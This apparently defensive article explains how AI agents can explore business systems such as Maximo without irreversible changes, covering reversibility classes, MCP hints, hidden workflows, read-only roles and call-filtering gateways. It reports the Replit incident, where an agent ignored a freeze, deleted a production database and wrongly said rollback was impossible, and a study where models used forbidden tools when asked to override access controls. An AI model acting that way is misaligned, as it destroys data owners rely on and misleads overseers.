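# How AI agents can explore live business software without making irreversible changes

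## What mapping a business system involves and how it can do harm

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions in software, step by step. Companies give agents access to the systems that hold their working records so that the agents can look up a customer, correct an invoice or schedule a repair. To do such work, an agent needs to know what screens the system has, what its fields mean, which values they accept and what each button does. Exploring, or mapping, a system means learning these things by using it, as people do when they click around in new software. But in a live business system, some clicks change real records or set off events outside the software, and some of those effects are permanent.

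### The system and the ways into it

A system of record is the software whose data a business treats as authoritative. If it lists a pump as out of service, planners, buyers and accountants all treat the pump as out of service. A typical example is IBM Maximo, an asset-management platform for organisations that maintain a lot of equipment. IBM's *SSLPL8_cd*, the index of the Maximo Manage documentation, lists modules for assets, inventory, purchasing, contracts and work orders, among others. The work order links these modules by recording the labour, parts and costs of one maintenance job. According to an IBM study guide, O'Reilly's *Chapter 8.1.1. Work order status*, creating a work order starts the maintenance process and also creates a historical record of the work. The live instance, whose records the business relies on, is called production.

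An agent can reach such a system in four ways. It can use the screens in a browser, as an employee does. It can send requests to the programming interface (API), which in Maximo can query, create, update and delete records. An IBM tutorial tells readers to store a Maximo API key for an agent's tools to use. The agent can also connect to the underlying database, where a write (any action that changes stored data or causes an effect outside the system) bypasses the application's checks. Finally, it can call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to give agents a list of named operations, such as "create a service request".

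The route an agent takes into a system affects what it can find out. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 729 tasks across three business platforms: ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext. Depending on the model, agents with off-the-shelf MCP tools completed 33 to 39% of the tasks, compared with 69 to 80% for agents that used the screens and 73 to 79% for agents that wrote their own API calls. Much of the shortfall came from operations missing from the tool lists. Newer models would presumably do better on all three routes, but they still couldn't call the missing tools. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, API agents solved 55 that screen agents failed, and screen agents solved 51 that API agents failed. One task that API agents failed was to act as another user. The API returned a success code but did nothing, while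 the browser allowed it in two clicks. A map made by one route may therefore be wrong for another.

Maximo's own assistant shows how quickly a tool that only reads data can gain ways to change it. In release 9.1, the assistant answers questions about work orders, assets and service requests, within the user's access rights and any limits the administrator sets. IBM's *Using the AI assistant* states that it cannot automate tasks or create or edit data. For release 9.2, from mid-2026, IBM's *Working smarter with agentic workflows in Maximo Assistant* advertises an assistant that plans and completes multistep tasks. The built-in tools it describes still search for and retrieve general knowledge, product guidance, data and summaries of asset condition. Through a separate MCP server, however, an agent can change a work order's status, create a follow-up work order or file a service request. Customers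 can connect their own agents to this server, as Reliabilityweb's *Introducing Maximo Application Suite 9.2* describes, and can offer their automation scripts, which are custom code that runs inside Maximo, as further tools. A customer request of July 2026, *Provide ability to control access to Automation Scripts and Workflow MCP tools*, says that the script and workflow tools lack the access control that Maximo's other MCP tools have. IBM lists the request as under review. Before letting an agent explore Maximo, an organization therefore needs to know which release and which server the agent will use, since "the Maximo assistant" can mean a program that only reads data or one that can also reach custom code.

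### Exploring and doing a task

When an agent does a task, somebody has asked for a particular change. For example, "Put the pump repair on hold until the seal arrives" implies one status change on one record, and a supervisor can check afterwards whether it happened. When an agent explores, nobody wants any record to change, so any write is a side effect, and it may go unnoticed because nobody is expecting it.

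This limits what one can infer about exploration from agents' good behaviour on assigned tasks. Bechard and colleagues audited every request in their experiment that changed data and found that unintended writes were rare. But their agents had instructions for each change, and most of the tasks needed only a few API calls. An agent that presses a button to learn what the button does cannot tell beforehand whether it will change any data.

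Exploration should produce a map, which is a record of the screens and the paths between them, the controls and their effects, the data fields, and the rules that connect them. The notes that Bechard and colleagues' agents kept while working give a fair idea of which parts are useful. The agents wrote 38 files across the three platforms. The procedure in each file was usually a single API call, and most of the text explained which field name belongs to which label on the screen, which values a field accepts, which API addresses exist, and what goes wrong. For example, switching on the "sales order required" setting in ERPNext allowed invoices without a sales order, the opposite of what the label suggests. The agents collected these notes while doing tasks, and the notes made later tasks cheaper on two of the three platforms.

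Documentation can supply part of a map without risk, but a given installation may behave differently. In an IBM community thread, *Cancel WO at status other than WAPPR* (2021), a user found that Maximo's demonstration system offered "cancel" for an approved work order, although IBM's documentation suggested that only orders waiting for approval could have that option. It helps if each entry in a map records its source (manual, observation or trial), the software version and the user role, because different roles may see different buttons.

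### A water utility with 8,000 controls

Suppose a water utility runs its maintenance on a platform like Maximo, with 200 screens and an average of 40 controls on each. An agent that tried every control once would try 8,000 of them. At ten seconds each, this would take about 22 hours, so time is not much of an obstacle. If one control in a hundred led to an irreversible change, the agent would make 80 such changes in its first day. A change is irreversible here if nobody can restore the earlier state, or undo the effect on others, with the means at hand. The figure of 8,000 is also too low, because the same control can behave differently depending on the state of the record, and a Maximo work order alone has ten standard statuses.

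One of the 200 screens shows the work order for a leaking pump. The tabs, the search box, the column that sorts the task list and the link to the pump's history only display information. Other controls save changes. If the agent changes the priority or the planned date and presses the save button, the new value replaces the old one, but the agent can restore the old value if it wrote it down.

A smaller group of controls triggers actions elsewhere, and the status field is the most important of them. When the agent sets the order to "approved", Maximo reserves the planned parts in the storeroom. If the order calls for a part that the utility buys directly from a supplier, approval can also lead to a purchase. An IBM support case about a fault, in which a purchase requisition appeared at one site but not at another, lists the steps: plan ten of an item for direct purchase, approve the work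 order, allow at least a minute for a scheduled task to run, then look for the requisition. An agent that approved the order, checked the purchasing screen immediately and saw nothing would wrongly record in its map that approval does not affect purchasing. An agent that tested only at the faulty site would make the same mistake even if it waited.

The utility may also have set up an automatic e-mail that gives the contractor a date and an address upon approval. Maximo has message templates, timed escalations and workflows for this. These are business rules, logic that runs automatically when a record changes, and the work-order screen may not show that they exist.

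### Which status changes are final

IBM has published what each work order status change does and which statuses can follow it. The table below draws on its *Work order statuses*, which describes version 7.6.

| New status | What else changes | Statuses available afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Maximo reserves the planned items; nobody can delete the order any longer | Six, including back to "waiting for approval" |
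| Completed | Any move or modification of the asset planned on the order takes effect | Closed |
| Closed | Reservations for unused items disappear; the order becomes a history record | None, apart from an edit of the history |
| Cancelled | The order becomes a history record | None |

A new work order waiting for approval can move to any of seven statuses, and three of them (completed, closed and cancelled) don't allow it to be reopened. An agent choosing at random would pick one of these three about 43% of the time. It could also skip the intermediate stages, because "closed" is available from every open status. If the system lets child work orders inherit status changes, one selection can change a whole group of orders.

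Richardson, an IBM support engineer, lists the same dead ends in *From the Maximo Support Desk* and adds that the limits also apply to any variants of the standard statuses that a customer creates. According to a support answer from IBM, users can cancel an approved order by first returning it to "waiting for approval", but only if nobody has reported actuals (hours worked or parts used) against it. Users can still edit the history of closed orders, but by default they can change only tasks and not labour, materials, services or tools, as Safari Books Online's *Chapter 8.1.2. Work plans* explains. Closing is also final in newer versions and for a related type of record, according to IBM's *Status of management of change records*.

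People run into this problem too. IBM's *The Nightmare of Accidentally Closed Work Orders* mentions a user who closed 350 work orders by accident, and offers no way to reopen them. To prevent such accidents, it recommends taking the right to close work orders away from everyone, including administrators, and giving users a substitute status, a variant of "completed", which a nightly job changes to "closed" after, say, 72 hours. Users can still correct the record during those hours. On Richardson's list, though, even a variant of "completed" leads only to "closed", so the delay protects the contents of the order better than its status.

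The rules for undoing a change differ between products, so an agent can't rely on what it learned about one when it uses another. According to Oracle's *Defining Work Order Statuses*, a work-order task can't be changed once it is closed or cancelled, much as in Maximo. In the IFS software that Wilhelmsen's *Work Order* documents, a user can reopen a finished work order, but finishing it deletes the reservations for any material not yet issued. An agent that relied on reopening would have to check whether the reservations were restored too.

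### The kinds of harm

Lost and altered records are the most obvious harm, and the loss can extend beyond the record on the screen. Closing a Maximo work order deletes the data on who was assigned to it, according to IBM's *Assignment data is deleted when the Work Order is Closed*. IBM's *IJ36912*, a fault report for version 7.6.1, describes a worse case, in which deleting a work order could also delete unrelated inspection results. Unwanted new records are a nuisance too. *Work Orders*, a post by Apyana (2026) on IBM's community forum, describes a company new to Maximo that created tasks on job plans in its live account, completed and closed them, and found that each had become a numbered work order that it could not delete. An agent experimenting in the same way would leave similar records behind.

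Triggered processes are harder to foresee. A documented feature creates the purchase requisition in the pump example, but defects can have the same result. Another fault in version 7.6.1, IBM's *IJ45665*, made Maximo create a purchase requisition and a purchase order from an unsubmitted draft requisition. A fault in one old version is little evidence about the current one, but it is a reason to doubt that an agent can explore safely by filling in forms and leaving them as drafts.

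Messages are irreversible. Once the contractor has read the e-mail and sent a van to the pumping station, the utility can only apologise and pay for the trip. The agent may not learn that a message went out if the system logs it on a screen the agent has not yet visited.

An agent can disclose sensitive data without writing anything to the system. Whatever it reads goes to the language model, which may run on another company's computers, and parts of it may end up in the map, such as employees' phone numbers, contract prices or the location of a vulnerable valve. Maximo's assistant can return only data that the user has the right to see. An agent that explores with a powerful administrator's API key can read far more, and it has reason to open everything.

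Load is usually the mildest of these harms. An agent can send queries faster than any employee, and exploration tends to involve queries that strain the system, such as a search without a filter or a report over all sites. These queries can do harm even if they change no records, for example by freezing the dispatchers' screens during a burst main.

### Three approaches

Read-only access lets the agent explore the live system while its account permissions, or another control that doesn't depend on the agent's restraint, block every change. A staging copy is a separate, longer-lived instance of the company's system, with the same configuration and some or all of the data, where the agent may make changes. A sandbox is a disposable, isolated environment that its operator can reset after any action, for example by restoring a virtual machine to a saved snapshot.

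Vendors use the word "sandbox" for both of the last two. Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, sells staging copies as sandboxes, while the sandboxes of Bechard and colleagues were isolated test installations in containers. Mistakes matter more in a staging copy, because it keeps the agent's changes until somebody removes them and may still have working connections to mail servers or suppliers. The labels "draft" and "live" can also be misread. The sample connection file in IBM's tutorial has one entry for the agent's "draft" version and one for its "live" version, but both contain the same server address, that of a demonstration system. A reader who replaced both with the production address would have a draft agent working on live records.

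## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Before an agent tries anything in a business system, somebody has to decide which actions it may take, and one criterion is whether the agent could return to where it started. This idea predates language models and comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. If a robot in training drives off a ledge, a person has to carry it back before it can continue. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, name two early answers to this problem. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues had the agent learn a reset policy, a second behaviour that returns it to its starting state, and used it to keep the agent out of states it could not reliably leave. Krakovna and colleagues instead penalised an agent for cutting itself off from states it could otherwise have reached, a measure they named relative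 reachability. Under this approach, closing a Maximo work order that is waiting for approval would bring a large penalty, since the number of statuses it can move to next falls from seven to none. Changing the order's priority would bring almost no penalty.

Both methods suit an agent that can practise and can check whether it has returned to an earlier state. In the water utility's live system, an agent learning by trial would have to close an order to find out that closed orders can't be reopened, and it may be unable to tell whether the contractor has read an e-mail. Someone therefore has to sort the actions in advance, using the documentation and the staff's knowledge of the installation.

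### Five classes

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi of Two Much Labs in Singapore published Reversibility Classes, a scheme for sorting actions by whether they can be undone. They wrote it for the tools that agents call through MCP. The examples in the table apply the scheme to the utility's work orders.

| Class | What recovery takes | Work-order example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Opening the pump's history | Act |
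| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Moving the planned date and moving it back | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a known, limited cost | Creating a test order and cancelling it, which leaves a history record | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing an order that an administrator could rebuild from a backup | Ask every time |
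| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | E-mailing the contractor a date and an address | Never act autonomously |

R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand. Whoever is acting must already have the right to write that state back without help. No outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An agent that moves the planned date of the pump repair by a week, and moves it back a minute later, has probably met all three conditions. If the contractor's planning system picked up the new date during that minute, the third condition is not met, even though the work order looks the same as before. An audit log can supply the record of the earlier state, but it doesn't give the agent permission to restore it or prevent others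 from seeing the change.

A backup cannot undo a disclosure, so the scheme always rates deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message afterwards. An organization cannot lower that class by making a local exception. When a notification merely accompanies another change, the scheme rates only the change. Approving a work order could therefore count as a status change that the agent can reverse, even if approval makes Maximo e-mail the contractor. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance. The stricter reading is safer for an exploring agent, so a status change that may e-mail outsiders belongs in R4.

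The class of an action also depends on the installation. Closing an order also deletes the data on who was assigned to it, so closing is R3 if an administrator can rebuild the order from last night's backup and R4 if there is no backup. An action with several effects takes the class of the worst one, and an unrated tool counts as R4. An organization can lower an action to R1 by saving the earlier state before every call, but the original class applies again if saving fails. A saved copy cannot justify a lower class for payments, access rights, disclosures or any automation that the change triggers. Few status changes in Maximo would qualify for the lower class, because so many of them trigger something else.

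The classes also hold only if a tool works as intended. They would not have covered the Maximo fault that turned an unsubmitted draft requisition into a purchase order, because Maximo's designers considered saving a draft a restorable action.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) had proposed a similar four-class scheme in April, in *Revisable by Design*, but for deciding how an agent should respond when a user changes the request halfway through. They mainly argue that the agent's past actions limit how well it can adapt, since even a better model or planner can't unsend an e-mail. They rate a sent e-mail as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi would put an e-mail to an outsider in R4. A correction may be good enough during a task, when the recipient was going to hear from the company anyway. But an exploring agent had no reason to write to the contractor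 at all, so R4 fits its case better. Zhai and colleagues also call actions that change nothing "idempotent", a term that ordinarily means repeating an action has no further effect. Closing a work order is idempotent in the ordinary sense, but it is also irreversible.

### Ratings for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, using AI to help draft and audit the ratings. They put 333 tools (62%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. An agent could therefore use only 31 of the 203 tools that change something (about 15%) without asking first.

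MCP has its own, coarser labels, called hints. A server's developer can mark a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as "open-world", meaning it deals with systems outside the server's domain. Under the MCP specification, clients are supposed to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. Using these hints, Waghmare and Sufi assigned read-only tools to R0 and all other open-world tools to R4. They assigned the remaining tools to R3 if they were marked as destructive and to R1 if not.

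Usable hints were available for 481 of the tools. The translated hint matched the registry for 363 of them and differed for 118, giving a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. All 13 compensable tools in the comparison differed, because no combination of hints means "compensable".

Some of these differences would change what an agent is allowed to do. If an organization required approval for everything from R2 upwards, relying on the hints would let an agent use 20 tools without approval that the registry rates R2 or higher, and would require approval for 41 that the registry rates below R2. Tools that look harmless are the most dangerous for an exploring agent. The registry puts ten of the 292 tools whose hints marked them as read-only in R4, and an agent that trusted the hints would use those ten freely.

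Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how often such a policy would interrupt people. They passed every call in 2,158 recorded runs from two public benchmarks through several policies to see where each would have stopped to ask. One benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions planted in an agent's data can hijack the agent. The other, tau-squared-bench, tests customer-service agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, produced all the runs.

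The class-based policy included a "session guard". Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could carry data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, this policy would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about one in five. Requiring approval for every write would have led to 1,895 requests, so the finer classes did not reduce the number of approvals. Of 770 attack-free runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have gone through without an approval request.

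The classes did better at stopping attacks. Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs. The session guard would have stopped that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple write policy and nine for a policy that required approval only for severe actions. The 11 cases that the session guard added to the write policy's 18 all came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can put data into the address it requests. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the figure fell to 18. This matters for exploration because an exploring agent reads a lot and follows many links.

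If an agent asked for approval at the same rate while trying each of the utility's 8,000 controls once, it would make about 1,740 requests. The real number would probably be higher, since the recorded agents were carrying out tasks and had no reason to press buttons just to see what they did. With that many requests, people supervising exploration click by click are likely to start approving without looking.

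### How far to trust the ratings

The registry's ratings are drafts, so when a rating and a hint disagree, either could be wrong. The only person who checked the ratings was Sufi, one of the two authors, who reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. An AI system proposed 139 of those ratings, which Sufi approved in a batch. Even so, only 75 of the 148 matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower.

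Agreement varied widely by class. Sufi's rating matched for 28 of the 34 sampled tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4. It matched for only one of the 31 tools in R1, and Sufi placed the other 30 higher. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it, the conditions that make R1 hard to meet. The registry is therefore least dependable for the class that would let an exploring agent change things without asking. An organization could reasonably treat no action as R1 until its own staff have tested how to reverse it. Even a tested reversal can do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made later.

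The researchers also ran 738 checks of the program that assigns classes, and it passed them all. But they derived the expected answers from the same rules that the program follows, so the checks are only weak evidence that those rules are right.

The AI system's proposals contained errors too. It suggested R0 for a browser tool named "browser_find" and overlooked an option that lets the tool save its output to a file. A database query can also look read-only and still change data. In SQL, the usual language for databases, a request for data begins with SELECT, but it can call a function that writes data. In the PostgreSQL database, for instance, SELECT nextval('order_number') takes the next number from a counter, so no one else will get that number. A query such as SELECT close_old_orders() would run whatever code the utility had stored under that name. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not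 treat the opening word as proof that a query only reads, and they lower the class only for narrowly defined forms of query. Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, list database queries among the actions that change nothing.

### Safe requests on the web

HTTP, the protocol behind websites and most programming interfaces, has had a similar label for decades. Every request names a method, such as GET or POST. A browser normally sends GET when somebody follows a link, and POST when somebody submits a form that changes something. The HTTP standard classes GET as "safe", so a simple rule could allow an exploring agent to send any GET request and block all other requests.

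In May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made pages open faster by loading them before the user clicked on their links. In the same week, the software company 37signals launched Backpack, an application for organizing personal information. Users soon complained that their Backpack pages were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog Signal v. Noise, explains that the accelerator was following the links on each page, including those labelled "delete". Backpack asked users to confirm deletions, but the confirmation ran as a script in the page, and the accelerator skipped it. The login gave no protection either, because the accelerator ran on the computers of people who had already logged in.

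Other people reported similar trouble. One reader commented that the accelerator had deleted sales leads from a company database, and another that it kept following the sign-out link in web mail. A third had built systems where opening a record for editing locked it for everyone else, so loading every link in advance would lock every record. An AI agent exploring from an employee's logged-in browser could cause all of these problems, and it would also open the edit screens on purpose.

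The developers of such applications had ignored a convention. The recommendation in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol* (Fielding), the version of the standard then in force, was that GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve information. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied in the comments that "should not" allows exceptions, and that many developers thought a login justified one. Willison (2005) first took the same view in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, but withdrew it because a malicious web page could also send dangerous GET requests through a visitor's logged-in session. According to *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005), Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded to a reporter that deletions should technically use buttons and not links. Google had made its program skip addresses containing a question mark, assuming that links for actions such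 as deletion would have one. Marissa Mayer of Google admitted that this assumption might be wrong.

Roy Fielding, who co-wrote the standard, had explained the problem three years earlier in a mailing-list message. HTTP requires the meaning of a GET request to be safe, but does not try to guarantee that its results are (Fielding, 2002). If a GET destroys a record, whoever built the application is at fault, but the record is still gone. A rule that lets an agent send any GET request therefore depends on the discipline of everyone who built the system, including any customer who added custom pages.

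Such a rule also blocks harmless requests. A GET request carries its search terms in the address, which can become too long for a complicated search, so many systems send searches by POST. A gateway, a program that inspects each call between the agent and the system, can't tell from the method alone whether a POST is a search or a write. InfoQ (2026) explains that such programs have to treat a POST as a change. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard, added a method for these searches called QUERY. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop) defines it as a request that can carry a long body like POST but is safe like GET. A gateway could therefore refuse POST and still allow complicated searches sent by QUERY.

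This will help only with business software that supports the new QUERY method. "Safe" still means only that the client neither requests nor expects a change, so a developer could make a QUERY request delete data just as easily as a GET request.

### The effects of hidden rules

A label can also describe an action correctly but be wrong about its consequences, because business rules make additional changes. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a developer instance of ServiceNow, which is a free practice installation with invented data. The instance contained more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows.

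The main example concerns company equipment that only people with enough security clearance may hold. Suppose a user has clearance level 3 and already holds three items, and an agent wants to assign the user two more, D and E, which both require level 3.

1. The agent assigns D, and the tool reports success.
2. The assignment starts a workflow that checks how many items the user holds. There are now more than three, so the workflow lowers the user's clearance to level 2.
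3. The lower clearance starts another workflow, which takes away every item that requires a higher level. The user loses D, along with any of the three older items that require level 3.
4. The agent assigns E, and the tool again reports success, although the user is no longer allowed to hold it.

Removing the new items would not repair this, because the workflow that lowered the user's clearance has no step that raises it, and the older items do not come back by themselves. To restore everything, the agent would need permission to edit clearance levels, and it would need to have recorded the user's earlier clearance and full list of items before it pressed a button that appeared to concern only item D. For an agent that saved only the record it was changing, "assign item" is at best hard to recover from, even though its name makes it look restorable.

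A single change can have many such effects. One sample log from Gupta and colleagues, for an update to an incident, contains 88 entries in four tables, 78 of them new.

To measure whether language models can predict these effects, the researchers wrote 234 tests. In 67 of them, the model is given a series of actions and must predict what will change in the database. In another 67, it is given the changes and must identify which actions caused them. In 50 tests, the model is given a record of actions that broke a company rule and must name the rule and the action responsible. In the last 50, an agent must complete a task of about 13 steps without breaking such rules. Experts wrote ten rules, such as a limit of three active incidents per user, and designed the action sequences so that hidden workflows would break these rules. The failure rates therefore don't measure how often models would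 fail in ordinary work.

The models were poor at predicting changes. Gupta and colleagues divided the number of changes a model predicted correctly by the number of changes that were either predicted or real. A prediction counted as correct only if the table, column, old value and new value all matched. On average, GPT-5.1 scored 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 22%. None of the three ever predicted the complete set of changes for a single action, partly because the models received no information about the starting state at that point. An agent exploring an unfamiliar system often lacks this information too.

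The researchers then tested whether agents do better when they receive an audit log as well as their tools' replies. The log listed every change with its old and new values. Each cell in the table gives the result without the log and then with it.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without breaking a rule | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22%, 32% | 2%, 14% | $0.14, $0.41 |
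| Gemini 3 Pro | 38%, 42% | 6%, 16% | $0.41, $0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32%, 58% | 4%, 30% | $1.79, $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26%, 36% | 8%, 14% | $3.08, $5.00 |

Each of the 50 tasks counts for 2%, so the exact ratios mean little, but all four models improved. The log had a larger effect on the tests where models had to identify which rule an agent had broken. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4% to 42%, and the scores of the other three models in those tests rose from 4–6% to 24–36%.

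Even with a log of the changes, Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in nearly half of the tasks it completed. The models lost track of records that several workflows had changed in turn, and none recognized the tasks that the rules made impossible. The log was also simpler than a real one because the researchers had removed technical system tables, in which some actions cause hundreds of changes. In a company, reading such logs often requires special access rights.

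These models date from late 2025, and current ones would presumably trace a long log better. But no model can predict from general knowledge that one company lowers a person's clearance after the fourth item, because someone at that company made up the rule.

Gupta and colleagues recommend that agents learn such rules by sending probe actions, small trials that test a guess about what triggers a workflow. They did not test this, but a practice installation like theirs would suit it, because it held only invented data and they had written a clean-up function for each type of task. On a live system, an agent can discover the clearance rule by probing only if it makes the assignment that triggers it. An agent with permission to read the workflow definitions could find the rule without assigning anything.

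## Exploring production through read-only access

With read-only access, an agent can study the utility's current workflow definitions, records and logs in production. A company can enforce this access through the application's permissions, a gateway, the database session, or a separate read-only copy of the database. An instruction in the prompt is the easiest measure to add, but it doesn't block any changes the agent tries to make.

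### An instruction in the prompt

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want. He had told the agent to change nothing during a freeze. According to SaaStr, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code and deleted the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

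Fortune reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. A language model's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence, and the database setup explains more. At the time, Replit's applications used one database for both development and live data, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. An agent experimenting during development could therefore reach the live records directly, and only its compliance with instructions protected them.

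The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. The Stack was sceptical of the affair, pointing out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covers database changes, that Lemkin had not published the exact prompts, and that "production" overstated the importance of a quickly built test project. These points make the damage less serious and leave some doubt about what the agent had been told. But the same setup would also have exposed a more valuable database.

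Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can no longer modify the production database and instead reads it through a read-only copy, called a read replica. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

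*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares instructions with enforcement, using 200 requests that tempted three models to use tools they weren't permitted to use. In one request, a supposed finance chief told an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay a refund. Without guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 49 to 69% of cases. A prompt that listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others reduced this to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a gateway removed the forbidden tools from the models' tool list, the rate was zero because the models could no longer choose them.

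These rates are higher than they would be in normal use, because the experiment forced the models to call a tool. In a further test, Uppala let them decline requests that no permitted tool could fulfil. With only the prompt to guide them, Haiku called no tool in 99% of those cases, but Llama held back in only 13%. All three are small models, and the best current ones presumably obey more reliably. But an agent exploring an application has many chances to make a mistake. If a fifth of the utility's 8,000 controls write data, and the agent presses one in a hundred of those despite its instructions, it makes 16 unwanted changes, with no error messages because nothing blocked them.

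An instruction is still worth writing, since it reduces the number of attempts that other controls have to catch.

### A restricted role in the application

Business software already controls what each user may do, so a company can give the agent a read-only account. In Maximo, administrators put users into security groups, which grant read, insert, save or delete access to each application. IBM's *Security groups overview* also lists separate permissions for object structures, the interfaces through which outside programs exchange data with Maximo. IBM's *Administering security groups in Maximo Application Suite in 9.1* lists the same access levels for the newer version.

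Adding an existing account, such as a maintenance planner's, to a read-only group does not make the account read-only. According to IBM, the highest privilege prevails when Maximo combines groups, so the planner's account can still save changes. An administrator can mark a group as independent to stop it from combining, but IBM explains that the group containing all users combines even with independent groups. If that group has the right to create service requests, the exploring agent has it too.

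Even the read level can allow more than reading. IBM's *Database Configuration READ Access* addresses why that level grants all options in Database Configuration, the application where administrators define Maximo's tables. Permissions can also differ between Maximo's screens and its integration interface. For example, a company may let a user approve purchase orders only below $10,000. According to IBM, when the approval arrives through the integration interface, Maximo applies the user's right to approve but not the limit. Testing an account on the screens is therefore weak evidence of what it can do through the API.

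ServiceNow has a role that removes rights instead of granting them. A user with this role can't create, update or delete records through the screens or the main scripting interface, whatever other roles they have, even while impersonating an administrator. ServiceNow's *Read-only role* recommends the role for audits. The role also suits mapping, because an account can combine it with the administrator role. Prashant, a contributor to ServiceNow's community forum, suggests this combination for customers who want to read every business rule and script without being able to change them. An agent with such an account could have read the rule that lowers a user's security clearance after the fourth item.

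By default, however, the read-only role leaves nine tables writable, including those for sessions, logs, user preferences and events. Presumably nobody could log in if the session table were read-only. An event in ServiceNow can trigger an e-mail or a script, so the event table deserves a closer look. Administrators can exempt more tables, so an organization should check the current list before relying on the role. If a write does succeed, the record's history normally shows which account made it, which is a good reason to give the agent its own account.

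### A gateway that filters calls

A gateway does not depend on the application's permissions. Uppala's gateway removes forbidden tools from the list the agent receives, then checks every call in case the model names a tool that wasn't on the list. In a local test, the median delay for retrieving the tool list was about 1.5 milliseconds. This gateway sorts tools by subject, with tags such as "payments" or "analytics", but an exploring agent needs one that sorts them by effect.

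*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on Era by Eon, a product that simulates a company. Era's code generates employees, customers, contracts, support tickets, engineering issues and chat messages, and loads them into simulated versions of business products that answer the same requests as the real ones. The benchmark uses ten of these simulated products, including Salesforce, the support system Zendesk, the issue tracker Jira and the chat system Slack. Era does not use language models to generate the company, so the same settings always produce the same records, and the researchers can compute the correct answer to each task from those records.

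The agent can try every operation of the ten systems, including deletions. The gateway passes reads on and blocks everything else, using these rules:

- A call to an MCP tool is a read only if the tool declares that it only reads.
- A direct web request is a read if its method is GET or HEAD, or if it is one of a few POST requests that the product uses for searches.
- A command to Amazon's cloud is a read if the name of the operation begins with a word such as "describe", "list" or "get".

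The gateway treats any call it doesn't recognize as a write, which is the safe default. The rules still have the same weaknesses as MCP hints and HTTP methods, and operation names can mislead too. In Amazon's real cloud, GetSessionToken issues new temporary credentials, although "Get" suggests a read. A misclassified call harms nobody in a simulated company, but a company that copied these rules for production would need to check the exceptions by hand.

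In most tasks, the gateway blocks each write and returns an error named "writes_disabled" with status code 403 ("forbidden") and a message that the environment is read-only and nothing changed. In a few tasks, it still blocks the write but returns the reply the real product would send after a successful change. These tasks test whether a model behaves the same when it isn't told that the environment is read-only.

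An explicit error is much better for mapping than a false success. An agent that receives a false success will note that the control works, and if it then rereads the record and finds the old value, it has to explain a contradiction that the gateway created. A refusal correctly indicates that the control tries to write. Sadon and colleagues' gateway also logs the full content of each refused call. On the utility's system, such a log would show which fields each button tries to change, and a person could copy that straight into the map.

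A gateway can block only requests sent through it. An agent that can also run commands on the same computer, or that finds a saved password, can reach the system by another route, and the gateway won't log it. A write that is misclassified as a read is logged as an ordinary read. Gateways can also block too much. In many older applications, the browser sends a POST request even when the user only changes tabs, so a gateway that blocks POST requests may leave the agent stuck on the first screen.

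### A read-only database session

Databases can reject changes themselves. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) argues that this matters more now that language models write programs for a single task and then discard them, because the database is the last place to reliably stop a bad write. In its experiments, models given the rules for valid data as text added more checks to their queries but often implemented them wrongly.

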